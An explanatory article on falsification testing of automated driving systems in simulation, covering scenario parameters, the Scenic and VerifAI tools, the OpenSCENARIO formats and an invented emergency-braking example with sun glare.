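# Simulation-Based Falsification of Automated Driving Systems over Scenario Parameters

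## What falsification in simulation is, with a worked example

In automated vehicle testing, falsification is the search for driving situations in which the vehicle's software breaks a stated safety requirement. The search runs in a simulator, a program that computes how the vehicle and other road users move. More elaborate simulators also compute what the vehicle's cameras and laser sensors (lidar) would register. A tester describes a family of situations by parameters such as speeds, distances and the height of the sun, and an algorithm picks the values to try. The search succeeds when it finds one situation that violates the requirement, giving engineers a specific failure to reproduce and fix.

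Driving on real roads cannot do this job alone. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated vehicle is 20% safer than an average human driver. Nobody can stage the dangerous cases with a live pedestrian, either. By the time of the survey, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles. New international rules on automated driving now require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

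### What testers put under test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as road type, weather and speed. These conditions make up its operational design domain. Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, performs only part of the task, under a human's supervision. Zhong and colleagues cover both in one survey because black-box methods, which use only the software's inputs and outputs, apply to either.

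A tester can target the full driving stack, a single assistance function such as automated emergency braking, or a single perception component, typically a neural network that marks the cars in a camera image. The full stack consists of the perception software that finds lanes, signs and obstacles, the prediction of where the obstacles will go, the planner, and the controller that turns the plan into steering and braking. Component tests take little compute to run in bulk but miss the interactions between components. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a car-detection network alone, on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and a complete driving agent in the open simulator CARLA. The second kind of test is "closed-loop", meaning that the software's decisions move the vehicle and the movement changes what the sensors receive next.

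Ordinary software testing methods are hard to apply to camera images. A tester usually sorts inputs into equivalence classes, sets of inputs that the program presumably treats alike, so that one member can represent the rest. Speed readings, for example, are easily sorted into those below, at and above the limit. Nobody can do this by hand for the raw pixels of a camera image. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, but the greater obstacle is that no one can write down which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian ahead, which is why engineers train a neural network on examples. Similarity in pixels is also no guide to similarity in meaning. A low sun changes nearly every pixel of a street scene without moving the pedestrian, while deleting a distant pedestrian may change only a few dozen pixels.

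*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a falsification toolkit of the same name, avoids this problem in two ways. First, it states the requirement for the vehicle as a whole, which is far easier than stating the correct perception output for every image, and judges the perception software by what the vehicle then does. Second, it searches over "semantic" features, such as the positions and types of the vehicles on the road, and the simulator turns each choice into pixels.

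### An invented emergency brake

The following example is invented. Its numbers describe no real product, and it is small enough to check by hand.

A car with automated emergency braking drives down a street at a speed v between 10 and 15 m/s (36 to 54 km/h). A pedestrian steps into its path d metres ahead, where d lies between 30 and 60, and stays there. The braking system takes 0.5 s to detect the pedestrian and react, and then slows the car at 7 m/s². During the delay the car covers v·delay metres. Braking to a standstill takes another v²/(2 × 7), or v²/14. What remains between the stopped car and the pedestrian is

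margin = d − v·delay − v²/14.

Two more parameters describe the sun's position. Its elevation above the horizon ranges from 0 to 60 degrees. Its relative azimuth, the horizontal angle between the car's heading and the sun, covers the full circle. When the elevation is between 8 and 11 degrees and the relative azimuth is within 9 degrees of straight ahead, glare washes out the camera image and the delay rises to 1.5 s.

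For the fastest car and the nearest pedestrian, v = 15 and d = 30. Without glare, the margin is 30 − 7.5 − 16.1 = +6.4 m. With glare, it is 30 − 22.5 − 16.1 = −8.6 m. The car would need another 8.6 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 11 m/s.

The whole family, defined by four parameters and their ranges, is a *scenario*. Fixing all four values gives a *concrete scenario*, which can be simulated, and the set of all possible combinations is the *parameter space*. The car under test is the *ego vehicle*. Each simulation run produces a *trace*, the recorded time series of positions, speeds and other logged data. The *specification* is the safety requirement in a form that a program can check on a trace. In this example, it requires the ego vehicle to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. A *robustness value* measures how far a trace is from breaking the specification, and is negative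 if the trace breaks it. Here the margin serves as the robustness value. A concrete scenario whose trace breaks the specification is a *counterexample*, and all the counterexamples together form the *failure region*. In the example, that region is entirely inside the glare window. Even there, the car fails only if it is travelling faster than about 12.5 m/s, and at 15 m/s it fails only if the pedestrian appears less than 38.6 m ahead.

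The choice of glare has real precedents. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after identifying four crashes in which a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software engaged had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one of the crashes, the car killed a pedestrian. The agency has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) states the concern that FSD may fail to detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond.

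### Once round the loop

A falsification tool starts with a *sampler*, which chooses a point in the parameter space. The simulator runs that concrete scenario with the system under test controlling the ego vehicle and returns a trace. A monitor checks the trace against the specification and computes the robustness value. The tool records the result; VerifAI, for instance, keeps counterexamples in an "error table" with one row for each and one column for each parameter. The sampler then chooses another point, either using the earlier results (*guided search*) or ignoring them (*blind sampling*, which includes grids and random draws).

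Three turns of the loop on the emergency brake might go like this:

| Run | v (m/s) | d (m) | Sun elevation | Relative azimuth | Delay | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 45 | 30° | 140° | 0.5 s | +28.7 m |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 40° | −60° | 0.5 s | +6.4 m |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 9° | 4° | 1.5 s | −8.6 m |

The drop in margin from the first run to the second would keep a guided search on fast cars and nearby pedestrians. The margin is the same at every sun position outside the glare window, so neither score could guide the search toward that window, and the third run landed in it partly by luck.

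Dreossi and colleagues ran the loop on a harder case in the robotics simulator Webots. Their ego vehicle had to steer around a disabled car and traffic cones blocking the road. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the controller began a lane change once the estimate fell below 15 metres. The specification required a minimum distance from the cones and no overshoot in the lane change. The sampler could vary the initial position and orientation of every object, the colour of the disabled car, and the ego vehicle's cruising speed and reaction time. By sampling these parameters, they found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The lane change then began too late and the ego vehicle hit the disabled car.

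A tester would be unlikely to list "orange car behind orange cones" as a test class in advance. The search could find the fault only because someone had made the disabled car's colour a parameter instead of fixing it as white.

### Falsification, proof and estimation

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification, formal verification and estimation. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software and physical machinery interact over time, as in a car or an aircraft.) Here x is whatever the tester varies, f(x) is the resulting trace, and ψ is the specification, the set of acceptable traces. Falsification looks for one x such that f(x) ∉ ψ. Formal verification must prove that f(x) ∈ ψ for every x. Estimation puts a probability distribution on x and seeks the probability that f(x) ∉ ψ. The survey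 also treats a mixed task, finding the most probable failure under that distribution.

A safety property is a requirement that some bad event never happens, so a single simulation run containing the event is enough to falsify it. A finite run can't falsify a requirement that something good *eventually* happens, because it might still happen after the run ends.

The emergency brake is simple enough to allow all three. The margin shrinks as v grows and as d falls, so without glare it is never smaller than the +6.4 m at v = 15 and d = 30. This proves that no failure exists outside the glare window. To estimate the probability of failure, suppose that all four parameters vary independently and uniformly over their ranges. The glare window then covers 5% of the elevations and 5% of the azimuths, and about 7% of the speed and distance combinations fail inside it, so the probability of failure is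 roughly 0.017%, or one run in 5,800. A different distribution would change this probability but not the counterexamples. For example, glare would be much more probable on a road that runs due east and fills with commuters shortly after sunrise. The falsifier would return the same kind of result, a single counterexample, whether failures occurred once in 5,800 runs or once in a billion.

It is rarely possible to prove that a real system meets its specification. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) point out in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that for hybrid automata, a standard mathematical model of software controlling a physical process, verification is undecidable in general even for simple safety requirements, meaning that no algorithm can always finish with the right answer. Their example is an automatic transmission with only two continuous state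 variables, vehicle speed and engine speed. The specification requires that, over 30 seconds, the vehicle stay below 120 km/h or the engine stay below 4,500 rpm. The model's lookup tables and input-dependent switching put it beyond the formal tools of the time, but falsification still found a throttle pattern that pushed both speeds over their limits.

A driving stack that contains neural networks is far harder to verify. Researchers have verified parts of the problem, for example that a planning algorithm causes no accident for which the ego vehicle would be to blame, but Zhong and colleagues knew of no method that verifies a whole ADS. Corso and colleagues add that proving by testing that a black box has no failures could require a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of samples.

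### Where the method came from

Falsification came to driving from control engineering. In 2010 Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues published *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*. They wrote requirements in a temporal logic, a formal notation for what must hold over time, and searched with a random walk that tended toward inputs with lower robustness values. A year later Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented the approach in *S-TaLiRo* as a toolbox for Matlab, which many automotive control engineers already used. On a benchmark with ten heated rooms, the toolbox found starting temperatures and an input signal that let a room get too cold. If a search runs out of time without finding a violation, S-TaLiRo returns the least robust trace it has seen, which shows where the design came closest to violating the requirement.

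The vocabulary of scenarios has a separate, largely German history. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) drew on discussions with members of PEGASUS, a government-funded research project. It proposed three levels of abstraction because the steps of a safety-guided development process make contradictory demands. Experts analysing hazards need plain language, whereas a test bench needs exact values in machine-readable form. A functional scenario is a verbal description, such as a car following a truck round a motorway curve. A logical scenario gives ranges for lane width, curve radius and vehicle positions, with probability distributions if the tester has them. A concrete scenario has one value for each. "Scenario" without an adjective, as in the emergency-brake example, means a logical scenario. *On Scenario Formalisms for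 Automated Driving* (2025) traces the rise of concrete scenarios to OpenSCENARIO, a machine-readable format that the firm VIRES promoted within PEGASUS and a related project before the standards body ASAM took it over.

Scenic and VerifAI, both from the University of California, Berkeley, combined the two lines of work. Scenic, which first appeared in a 2018 technical report, is a programming language for describing scenarios as probability distributions. Its designers wanted to generate varied scenes that still made sense. Fremont and colleagues observe that if a dozen cars are placed uniformly at random, some will face sideways or overlap. VerifAI, which followed in 2019, uses a Scenic program to describe the environment and adds the samplers and temporal-logic monitor that falsification needs. VerifAI's creators have since used Scenic on Apollo, an industrial driving platform, in simulation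 and on a physical test track.

Recent work in this line includes *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that pairs abstract scenarios with specifications containing several objectives. There is some disagreement about how a scenario language should work. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) class Scenic as operational, meaning that the programmer must spell out how each situation unfolds. They prefer a newer language in the OpenSCENARIO family, in which the programmer states only the conditions a situation must meet, such as one car starting 10 to 20 metres behind another and finishing ahead of it, and software finds a sequence of manoeuvres that meets them.

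## Writing a family of driving situations as a program

Four independent ranges describe the emergency-brake example completely, but in most driving situations some values depend on others. For example, where a parked car can stand depends on where the kerb runs and how wide the car is. In Scenic, the tester writes a program instead of a list of ranges, so one value can depend on another and a single line can rule out impossible combinations.

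Scenic's syntax resembles Python's, but some expressions have random values, so a program defines a probability distribution. Fremont and colleagues define each sample from this distribution as a pair consisting of a *scene* and a *policy*. The scene gives the starting value of every property of every object, along with global settings such as the weather. The policy is a function that takes the run's history and returns the scripted road users' actions, such as throttle settings, for the next time step. The simulator, not Scenic, computes the resulting motion using its own physics.

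### The emergency brake in thirteen lines

In the syntax of Scenic 3, the current major version, the example might look like this:

```
 1  param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
 2  param carla_map = 'Town01'
 3  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
 4  param sunElevation = Range(0, 60)
 5  param sunAzimuth = Range(-180, 180)
 6  lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
 7  ego = new Car on lane.centerline,
 8      with speed Range(10, 15)
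 9  walker = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(30, 60),
10      with regionContainedIn None
11  require walker in lane
12  require (distance to intersection) > 80
13  terminate after 10 seconds
```

Lines 1 and 2 choose a road map and the matching town in the CARLA simulator. Line 3 loads a library that defines cars, pedestrians, lanes and junctions for CARLA, because Scenic itself has only general geometric concepts. Lines 4 and 5 set the sun's elevation and its azimuth relative to the car, each drawn uniformly from its range. A `param` value has no built-in meaning in Scenic, so a little interface code would have to use these two parameters, whose names are invented, to set the lighting.

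Line 6 picks a lane of the map uniformly at random. Lines 7 and 8 put the ego vehicle at a random point on the lane's centre line with a starting speed of 10 to 15 m/s. The program doesn't set the vehicle's heading, so it faces the direction of traffic. Line 9 puts a pedestrian 30 to 60 metres ahead of the front bumper, and line 10 lifts the library's default rule about where pedestrians may stand. "Ahead" means straight ahead, so on a bend the pedestrian could end up in a field. Line 11 excludes those cases. Line 12 keeps the ego vehicle away from junctions, and line 13 ends the run.

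The ego vehicle has no scripted behaviour because the system under test is supposed to drive it. CARLA's guide to Scenic contains a similar program that scripts the ego vehicle's emergency braking in a few lines of Scenic. That program is a good way to learn the language, but it doesn't test an outside system.

The program also leaves out the safety requirement, which the tester gives to VerifAI's monitor separately. The safety requirement shouldn't be written as a `require` line, because `require` restricts which situations belong to the scenario. Adding `require always (distance from ego to walker) > 1` would make Scenic discard every run in which the car hit the pedestrian, and the tester is looking for those runs.

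### Placing objects

In Scenic, phrases such as `on`, `ahead of` and `with` are *specifiers*. Each one sets some properties of an object and may depend on others. For example, `left of spot by 0.5` leaves half a metre between the spot and the side of the car, so it needs the car's width, which depends on the model. If the author adds `with model BUS`, the vehicle's centre moves further from the spot and nothing else in the program has to change. Scenic uses these dependencies to decide the order of evaluation, and reports an error if they form a loop or if two specifiers set the same property.

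Local frames of reference matter just as much. The phrase `facing Range(-5, 5) deg` points a car within five degrees of north, which is wrong on nearly every street. Adding `relative to roadDirection` points it within five degrees of the traffic direction wherever it is. Fremont and colleagues model a badly parked car by turning it 10 to 20 degrees to either side of that direction.

A named random value stays the same throughout a scene. If `gap = Range(5, 15)` sets the distance both in front of the ego vehicle and behind it, the two gaps are always equal. Writing `Range(5, 15)` separately for each gap would make them independent. An author who overlooks this can remove a dimension from the parameter space without noticing.

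### Behaviour over time

The thirteen lines start with the pedestrian already in the road. To make the pedestrian step out as the car approaches, the author writes a *behaviour*, a function that runs alongside the simulation:

```
behavior StepOut(gap):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do CrossRoad()
```

`wait` lets one time step pass without an action, and `CrossRoad` stands for any user-defined walking behaviour. At each step Scenic collects the actions of all scripted road users, sends them to the simulator, and reads back everyone's position and speed. The pedestrian therefore reacts to what the ego vehicle does, which matters when nobody knows how the system under test will drive.

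Interrupts add complications to an existing behaviour without rewriting it:

```
behavior Commute():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(12)
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < 20:
        take SetThrottleAction(0)
    interrupt when (distance from self to walker) < 8:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

This car follows its lane at 12 m/s. It comes off the throttle within 20 metres of the ego vehicle and brakes hard within 8 metres of the pedestrian. Scenic checks both conditions at every step, and if both hold, the lower clause takes precedence. Once neither holds, lane following resumes where it left off. A behaviour can also have an invariant, such as staying on the road. Scenic discards any run that violates the invariant unless the program includes code to recover.

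Constraints can cover time as well. `require eventually ego in intersection` keeps only the runs in which the ego vehicle reaches a junction. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) extended `require` to any formula in linear temporal logic, so that an author can state the order of events directly. Scenic 3.0 also checks visibility by tracing rays through the actual shapes of objects. Earlier versions considered only distance and viewing angle, so a parked van did not hide the pedestrian behind it. Earlier versions also required every object to be visible from the ego vehicle unless the author said otherwise, but version 3 changed that default, according to Scenic's release notes.

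### Building scenarios from smaller ones

An author can give a scenario a name and use it as a part of another:

```
scenario Main():
    setup:
        ego = new Car
    compose:
        do Roadworks() for 30 seconds
        do choose {Jaywalker: 2, Cyclist: 1, StoppedVan: 1}
        do shuffle Jaywalker, Cyclist, StoppedVan
```

The lines under `compose` run in sequence. Roadworks last 30 seconds, then one of three events happens, and then all three happen in random order. Two scenarios separated by a comma on one `do` line would run at the same time. Each part can state preconditions, and Scenic chooses only among the parts whose preconditions hold. With the weights above, Scenic chooses the jaywalker with probability one half. On a road with nowhere for a van to stop, the probability rises to two thirds.

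Composition changes the parameter space because different members of one scenario can have different parameters. For example, a jaywalker has a walking speed, but a van does not. Scenic also makes the `choose` and `shuffle` draws during the simulation, so a search algorithm that sets its values beforehand cannot control them. An author who wants the algorithm to control the choice has to make it an explicit parameter and branch on it in the `compose` block.

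### Drawing a concrete scenario

Scenic uses rejection sampling, which draws all the random values, checks every requirement, and starts again if any fails. The accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program defines, which is not always the one its author intended. Suppose half the positions on a map are on straight road, and at the other half the lane bends away after 40 metres. The pedestrian's distance d is uniform between 30 and 60 before the check, so a third of the draws have d below 40. Line 11 rejects the longer distances on the bends, so half of the accepted scenes have d below 40.

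A soft requirement needs to hold only part of the time. With `require[0.5] B`, Scenic enforces condition B with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores it. If B would hold in 10% of scenes anyway, it holds in 55% of the generated scenes, because it holds in all of the half where Scenic enforces it and in 10% of the rest. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, the tool first decides which soft requirements to enforce, then draws values and checks them, and keeps the same decision if it has to reject the values and draw again. If it made a new decision before each draw, 90% of the draws with B enforced would be rejected, and B would hold in only about 18% of the accepted scenes, well below the specified 50%.

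Rejection can waste a lot of work, so Scenic first prunes regions where no valid scene exists. A car 2 metres wide fits on a road 7 metres wide only if its centre lies in the middle 5 metres, so Scenic samples only there. A car that must enter a junction within 10 seconds and cannot exceed 15 m/s has to start within 150 metres of the junction. If two cars must be within 30 metres of each other and at right angles, only stretches of road near a crossing road qualify. Scenic can do this partly because it forbids branching on random values outside behaviours, which keeps the geometry simple enough to analyse in advance.

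Fremont and colleagues found that reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds, and that pruning could cut that number by a factor of three or more. Contradictory requirements would keep the sampler going forever, so the tool has a default limit on attempts. Requirements that apply over time take more computation, since the tool may have to run much of a simulation before rejecting it.

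### Handing a range to the search

So far every value comes from a random draw, which is blind sampling. To put VerifAI in charge, the author replaces `Range` with `VerifaiRange` in lines 4, 5, 8 and 9 and adds one line:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
```

According to Scenic's documentation, the compiler gathers all such ranges and passes them to VerifAI as one parameter space. For each scene, Scenic gets a point in that space from VerifAI before sampling anything else. The setting `'ce'` selects cross-entropy sampling, a guided method that shifts its draws towards values that gave low scores, provided it receives each run's score. Without that setting, VerifAI uses a Halton sequence, which covers the ranges evenly without using the scores. The user can also give the cross-entropy sampler a starting distribution, such as a bell curve around a suspect speed.

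The lane and starting point in lines 6 and 7 stay random, so the same speed, distance and sun position can score well on one street and badly on another. This adds noise to the scores that guide the search. VerifAI may also propose a point that a `require` line then rejects. Scenic lets the author set a score for such points so that the search can learn to avoid them.

### OpenSCENARIO and the question of who solves the constraints

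Industry mostly describes scenarios in two formats from the standards body ASAM. The XML format, which ASAM (2026) updated to version 1.4.0 in May, works like a storyboard. Stories contain acts and manoeuvres, and when a condition becomes true, a trigger starts an event and its actions. The emergency brake might become "when the car is within 40 metres, the pedestrian walks". The 40 can be a parameter, and ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* describes a separate file that supplies such values when the scenario loads. The scenario's author has already specified who does what and when, so a tool has little to solve.

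The other format is a domain-specific language (DSL), which ASAM updated to version 2.2.0 in March. Bartocci and colleagues prefer it to Scenic because a scenario that has a car going from 30 to 90 km/h allows any speed profile in between. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* defines the meaning of a scenario as the set of traces it accepts. Scenario writers combine smaller behaviours with `serial`, `parallel` and `one_of`, much as in Scenic. The standard deliberately gives no procedure for producing an accepted trace, because one user may want a single example and another a representative variety. Each toolmaker therefore has to supply its own solver.

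As with Scenic's `require`, acceptance is separate from passing the test. Traces that the scenario rejects are out of scope, and test criteria apply only to the accepted ones. Because nobody controls the vehicle under test, it can drive in a way that takes the run out of scope, according to the standard. If a scenario calls for the ego vehicle to overtake and it stays behind instead, the run does not count for or against the vehicle.

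The DSL's forerunner is the Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL) from Foretellix, a company that makes testing tools for automated driving. Foretellix took part in developing the ASAM language, and its *M-SDL 20.10 Release* states the intention to converge the two. M-SDL, which appeared after the first version of Scenic, has declarative constraints and composition. Fremont and colleagues point out that probability distributions are optional in M-SDL, whereas in Scenic they define what a program means. The ASAM language has a similar gap. ASAM's *Annex C* says that some planned distribution functions are missing and shows how to use external functions instead.

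| Language | What the author writes | Random values | What finds concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | Placements, behaviours, constraints | Built in | Scenic's sampler, or VerifAI |
| OpenSCENARIO XML | Triggers, events, actions | In a separate file | Little left to solve |
| M-SDL | Conditions and composed behaviours | Optional | The toolmaker's solver |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Conditions that a trace must meet | Ranges; some distributions need external functions | The toolmaker's solver |

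Until recently, the only such solvers for the DSL were proprietary. Bartocci and colleagues describe RoadLogic as the first open-source framework that generates simulations from DSL scenarios. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and logical rules and a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy them all. A rule might be that a car is in the left lane at step 5 if it was in the right lane at step 4 and changed lanes.

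The DSL text for an overtaking manoeuvre has three phases. The overtaking car must end the first phase in the lane to the left of the other car, the second 1 to 10 metres ahead of it, and the third 5 to 10 metres ahead in the same lane as the other car. RoadLogic turns the phases into an automaton, a diagram of states whose transitions carry these conditions, and encodes it as logical rules along with some simple physics. The solver then searches for a plan, lengthening it one step at a time if necessary. The plan gives each car a series of waypoints with deadlines. A motion planner drives the simulated cars between waypoints, and a monitor built from the same automaton then checks that the trace is an overtaking manoeuvre.

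Bartocci and colleagues report that RoadLogic produces simulations satisfying the specification within minutes. Scenic needs only a few seconds for a simple placement problem, but an overtaking manoeuvre is much harder to find by random sampling because most draws would produce no overtaking at all. In Scenic, a programmer would script the manoeuvre by hand. RoadLogic's weakness is that it plans for every car in advance, using a known motion planner. If an unfamiliar driving system controlled one of the cars, that car might miss its waypoints, and the monitor would then reject the run.

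### Programs written by language models

Both routes still need someone who knows the language. ScenicNL (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) used language models to turn police crash reports into Scenic programs. It chained several prompts and used compiler feedback to get the syntax right. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) argues that programs with correct syntax could still depart from what the report described, and that ScenicNL made no use of the sketch that often comes with a report.

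Their own pipeline uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to read the crash summary, the sketch and the relevant traffic rules and fill in a form with fixed fields: weather, time of day, road layout, number of lanes, what each vehicle was doing and where, and which rule somebody broke. Another prompt has the model check each field against the evidence. Ordinary code then copies the fields into a Scenic template that covers four road layouts, so the model never writes Scenic itself and valid syntax comes from the template.

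Safa and colleagues compared the model's forms for 50 US crashes with forms filled in by people. The model was right on all the weather and road fields and on 97 to 98% of the fields for vehicles and traffic rules. The errors came mostly from ambiguous arrows in the sketches and from legal wording that is hard to make precise. These rates measure how well the model read the reports. Safa and colleagues give no separate figure for how many programs ran without error.

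They then generated 2,000 variants of each scenario in CARLA, with the open-source driving stack Autoware controlling the car, and had two people rate how well 20 samples matched the original reports. For the best road layouts, more than 80% of the ratings were full matches. The scenarios also reliably produced the traffic violations in the reports, but a violation written into a scenario is weak evidence about the driving system's judgement. In one case, the report gave brake failure as the cause, and the program reproduced the violation by forcing a car into the junction.

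### What the author leaves out

A search can find only the situations that the program allows, so the defaults in that pipeline can exclude failures. Crash reports often omit speeds, and the converter then assumes 10 m/s, which the template widens to a range of 8 to 12 m/s. "Daytime" always becomes twelve noon. The emergency brake fails only above about 12.5 m/s and only with the sun between 8 and 11 degrees above the horizon, so with these defaults no algorithm or amount of computing could find a failure. The smallest margin a search could find is 13.7 metres, at 12 m/s with the pedestrian 30 metres ahead.

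The choice of distribution matters less than the choice of range. Suppose the author keeps the sun's full range of 0 to 60 degrees but draws the elevation from a bell curve centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 10. Only about 0.12% of the draws then fall in the glare window, instead of 5%, and random sampling needs roughly 240,000 runs per failure instead of 5,800. The failures are still within the range, though, and the author can avoid the slowdown by giving VerifAI the elevation as a plain range.

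On the other hand, a program can contain situations that its author never thought of. Fremont and colleagues simulated an automated driver turning right at a junction while another car ran a red light. They varied the other car's speed and the moment the lights changed, and let Scenic pick any four-way junction on the map. VerifAI ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps. The specification required the cars to stay more than 5 metres apart, and about 21% of the runs on one map and 17% on the other violated it. The timing of the lights mattered most. Among junctions, the automated driver failed most often at those with four-lane approaches and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where both cars tended to merge into the same lane at once. Turning radius was not a parameter, but it varied because the program allowed any four-way junction and the maps contained many.

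Scenario writers can start from a very general scenario and narrow it, or start from one known failure and loosen it. Scenic's `mutate` statement loosens a scenario automatically by adding random noise to an object's position and heading. Crash reports supply situations that a writer might not think of, but they are mostly ones where human drivers failed, and neural networks fail in different situations.

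None of this answers the objection completely. A map supplies only the junctions that are on it, and `mutate` will never change a car's colour unless somebody extends it. But the program is a written record of what the tests covered. Its thirteen lines show that the tests include one pedestrian, who stands still, and no parked van. The reader also has to know the library, because CARLA's Scenic library picks a weather preset at random whenever the program does not set one. Some of the runs will therefore be wet, even though rain appears nowhere in the program.

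## Scenario parameters in place of equivalence classes

A tester who lets one member of an equivalence class stand for the rest needs a reason to trust it. If a program sounds a warning when a car exceeds 50 km/h, the code makes a single comparison, so a warning at 60 km/h means there will also be one at 90. A Scenic program also groups situations together, but a tester can't justify simulating only a few typical ones in the same way if the driving system learned from examples, because its code contains no such comparison. Menzel and colleagues lean towards this shortcut when they recommend deriving concrete scenarios by combining "representative discrete values" for each parameter.

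### Programs, cells and outcomes

*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff et al., 2026) defines a scenario class as a set of concrete scenarios that share certain fixed characteristics, such as heavy rain or a left turn at an unsignalised intersection. A whole scenario program is one candidate for an equivalence class, but the system under test may behave differently across scenarios that share a description. In the emergency-brake program, some runs end 28.7 metres short of the pedestrian and others end in a collision. In *ScenicRules*, a single program in which an oncoming car turned left across the ego vehicle's path produced two different failures. The ego vehicle failed to yield and crashed in one run, and swerved off the drivable road in another.

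A tester could instead cut each parameter's range into intervals and treat each resulting cell as a class. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, warn that any such division leaves gaps in which safety violations can go undiscovered, while a very fine one produces many redundant tests. In the emergency-brake example, a tester might divide the sun's elevation into six 10-degree intervals and test the middle of each (5, 15, 25 degrees and so on). None of these values lies between 8 and 11 degrees, so no test has any glare, however finely the tester divides the other three ranges. The cells from 0 to 10 and from 10 to 20 degrees both contain failures, but both of their representatives pass. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier work by Mori and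 colleagues in which a grid left out scenarios more critical than any it included.

Concrete scenarios with the same outcome form a true equivalence class, at least as far as passing and failing go. The failure region is one such class. But a tester can't use it to choose tests, because the purpose of the testing is to find it.

In falsification, engineers still use the program as the unit for writing, reviewing and counting scenarios. They no longer assume that one member of a program represents the rest, so a falsifier may run thousands of simulations within a single program.

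Scenario parameters are a good substitute for equivalence classes only if three conditions hold, and each can fail. The parameters have to include the factors that determine the outcome. Nearby parameter values should usually give similar outcomes, since otherwise the results so far can't be used to predict outcomes at the points in between or to guide the search. The listed scenarios, with their parameter ranges, also have to cover the operational design domain.

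### When a parameter is missing

Suppose the emergency-brake program leaves out the sun's height and varies only speed and distance. If the simulator keeps the sun at its midday height, every run passes, and the smallest margin anyone can find is 6.4 metres. Repeating a run gives the same result. Nothing in the results suggests that a parameter is missing.

If the simulator picks a sun position at random instead, the fastest car with the nearest pedestrian crashes in about 1 run out of 400 and stops in time in the rest. The same concrete scenario now both passes and fails, so the engineers can tell that their list is missing a factor that affects the outcome. Once they add the sun's elevation and azimuth, each point in the parameter space has a single outcome again. Rerunning a concrete scenario is therefore a quick way to check for missing parameters, but it works only when the missing factor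 varies between runs.

Real simulators can also give different results for identical settings. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine's results diverged.

Another experiment by Bulat and colleagues shows how hard it is to know which parameters belong on the list. They placed 14 different objects at the roadside, one at a time, each reaching half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 metres free. A driving agent called TFv6, which uses a camera, lidar and radar, did not pass the vending machine in two of three runs or the plastic chair in two of three. It passed the other twelve objects, including a trampoline and a dog house, every time. Four other agents passed all fourteen in every run. Four failures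 to pass in 42 runs is thin evidence, as Bulat and colleagues acknowledge. If the effect is real, though, tests of TFv6 need to include object type as a parameter, while tests of the other four agents do not.

No general method determines which parameters to include. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022) states that no single way of parameterising scenarios is best, because scenarios differ so much. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that a logical scenario covers less than the verbal description behind it, because its author may not have identified every influential factor. In *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021) say that they watched simulations of the Apollo driving system and varied whatever seemed to make the simulations interesting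 and diverse.

Zhong and colleagues use a helpful checklist that sorts parameters into five layers: the road itself, fixed installations such as traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, movable objects and their manoeuvres, and the environment, including weather and light. At least 15 of the 32 studies in their survey varied only the movable objects, so those studies could not have found the glare failure.

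Adding a parameter is also useless if the simulator does not compute its effect. Neurohr and colleagues note that a search can find only the dangers that its parameters influence and its simulator reproduces. For example, varying the sun's position will not expose failures caused by glare if the simulator does not model glare in the camera image.

### When nearby values behave differently

The second premise, which Neurohr and colleagues call smoothness, is that a slight change in the parameters only slightly changes the quantity of interest. If it holds and the rate of change has a known limit, one test can represent a whole region. For example, when the emergency brake is tested without glare in the middle of its ranges, at 12.5 m/s with the pedestrian 45 metres ahead, the margin is 27.6 metres. Each extra metre per second reduces the margin by at most 2.64 metres anywhere in the range,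 and each metre closer to the pedestrian reduces it by exactly one metre. The worst corner is 2.5 m/s faster and 15 metres closer, so its margin is at most 21.6 metres smaller, which leaves at least 6 metres. This run and the two rates therefore show that no combination of speed and distance in these ranges fails without glare.

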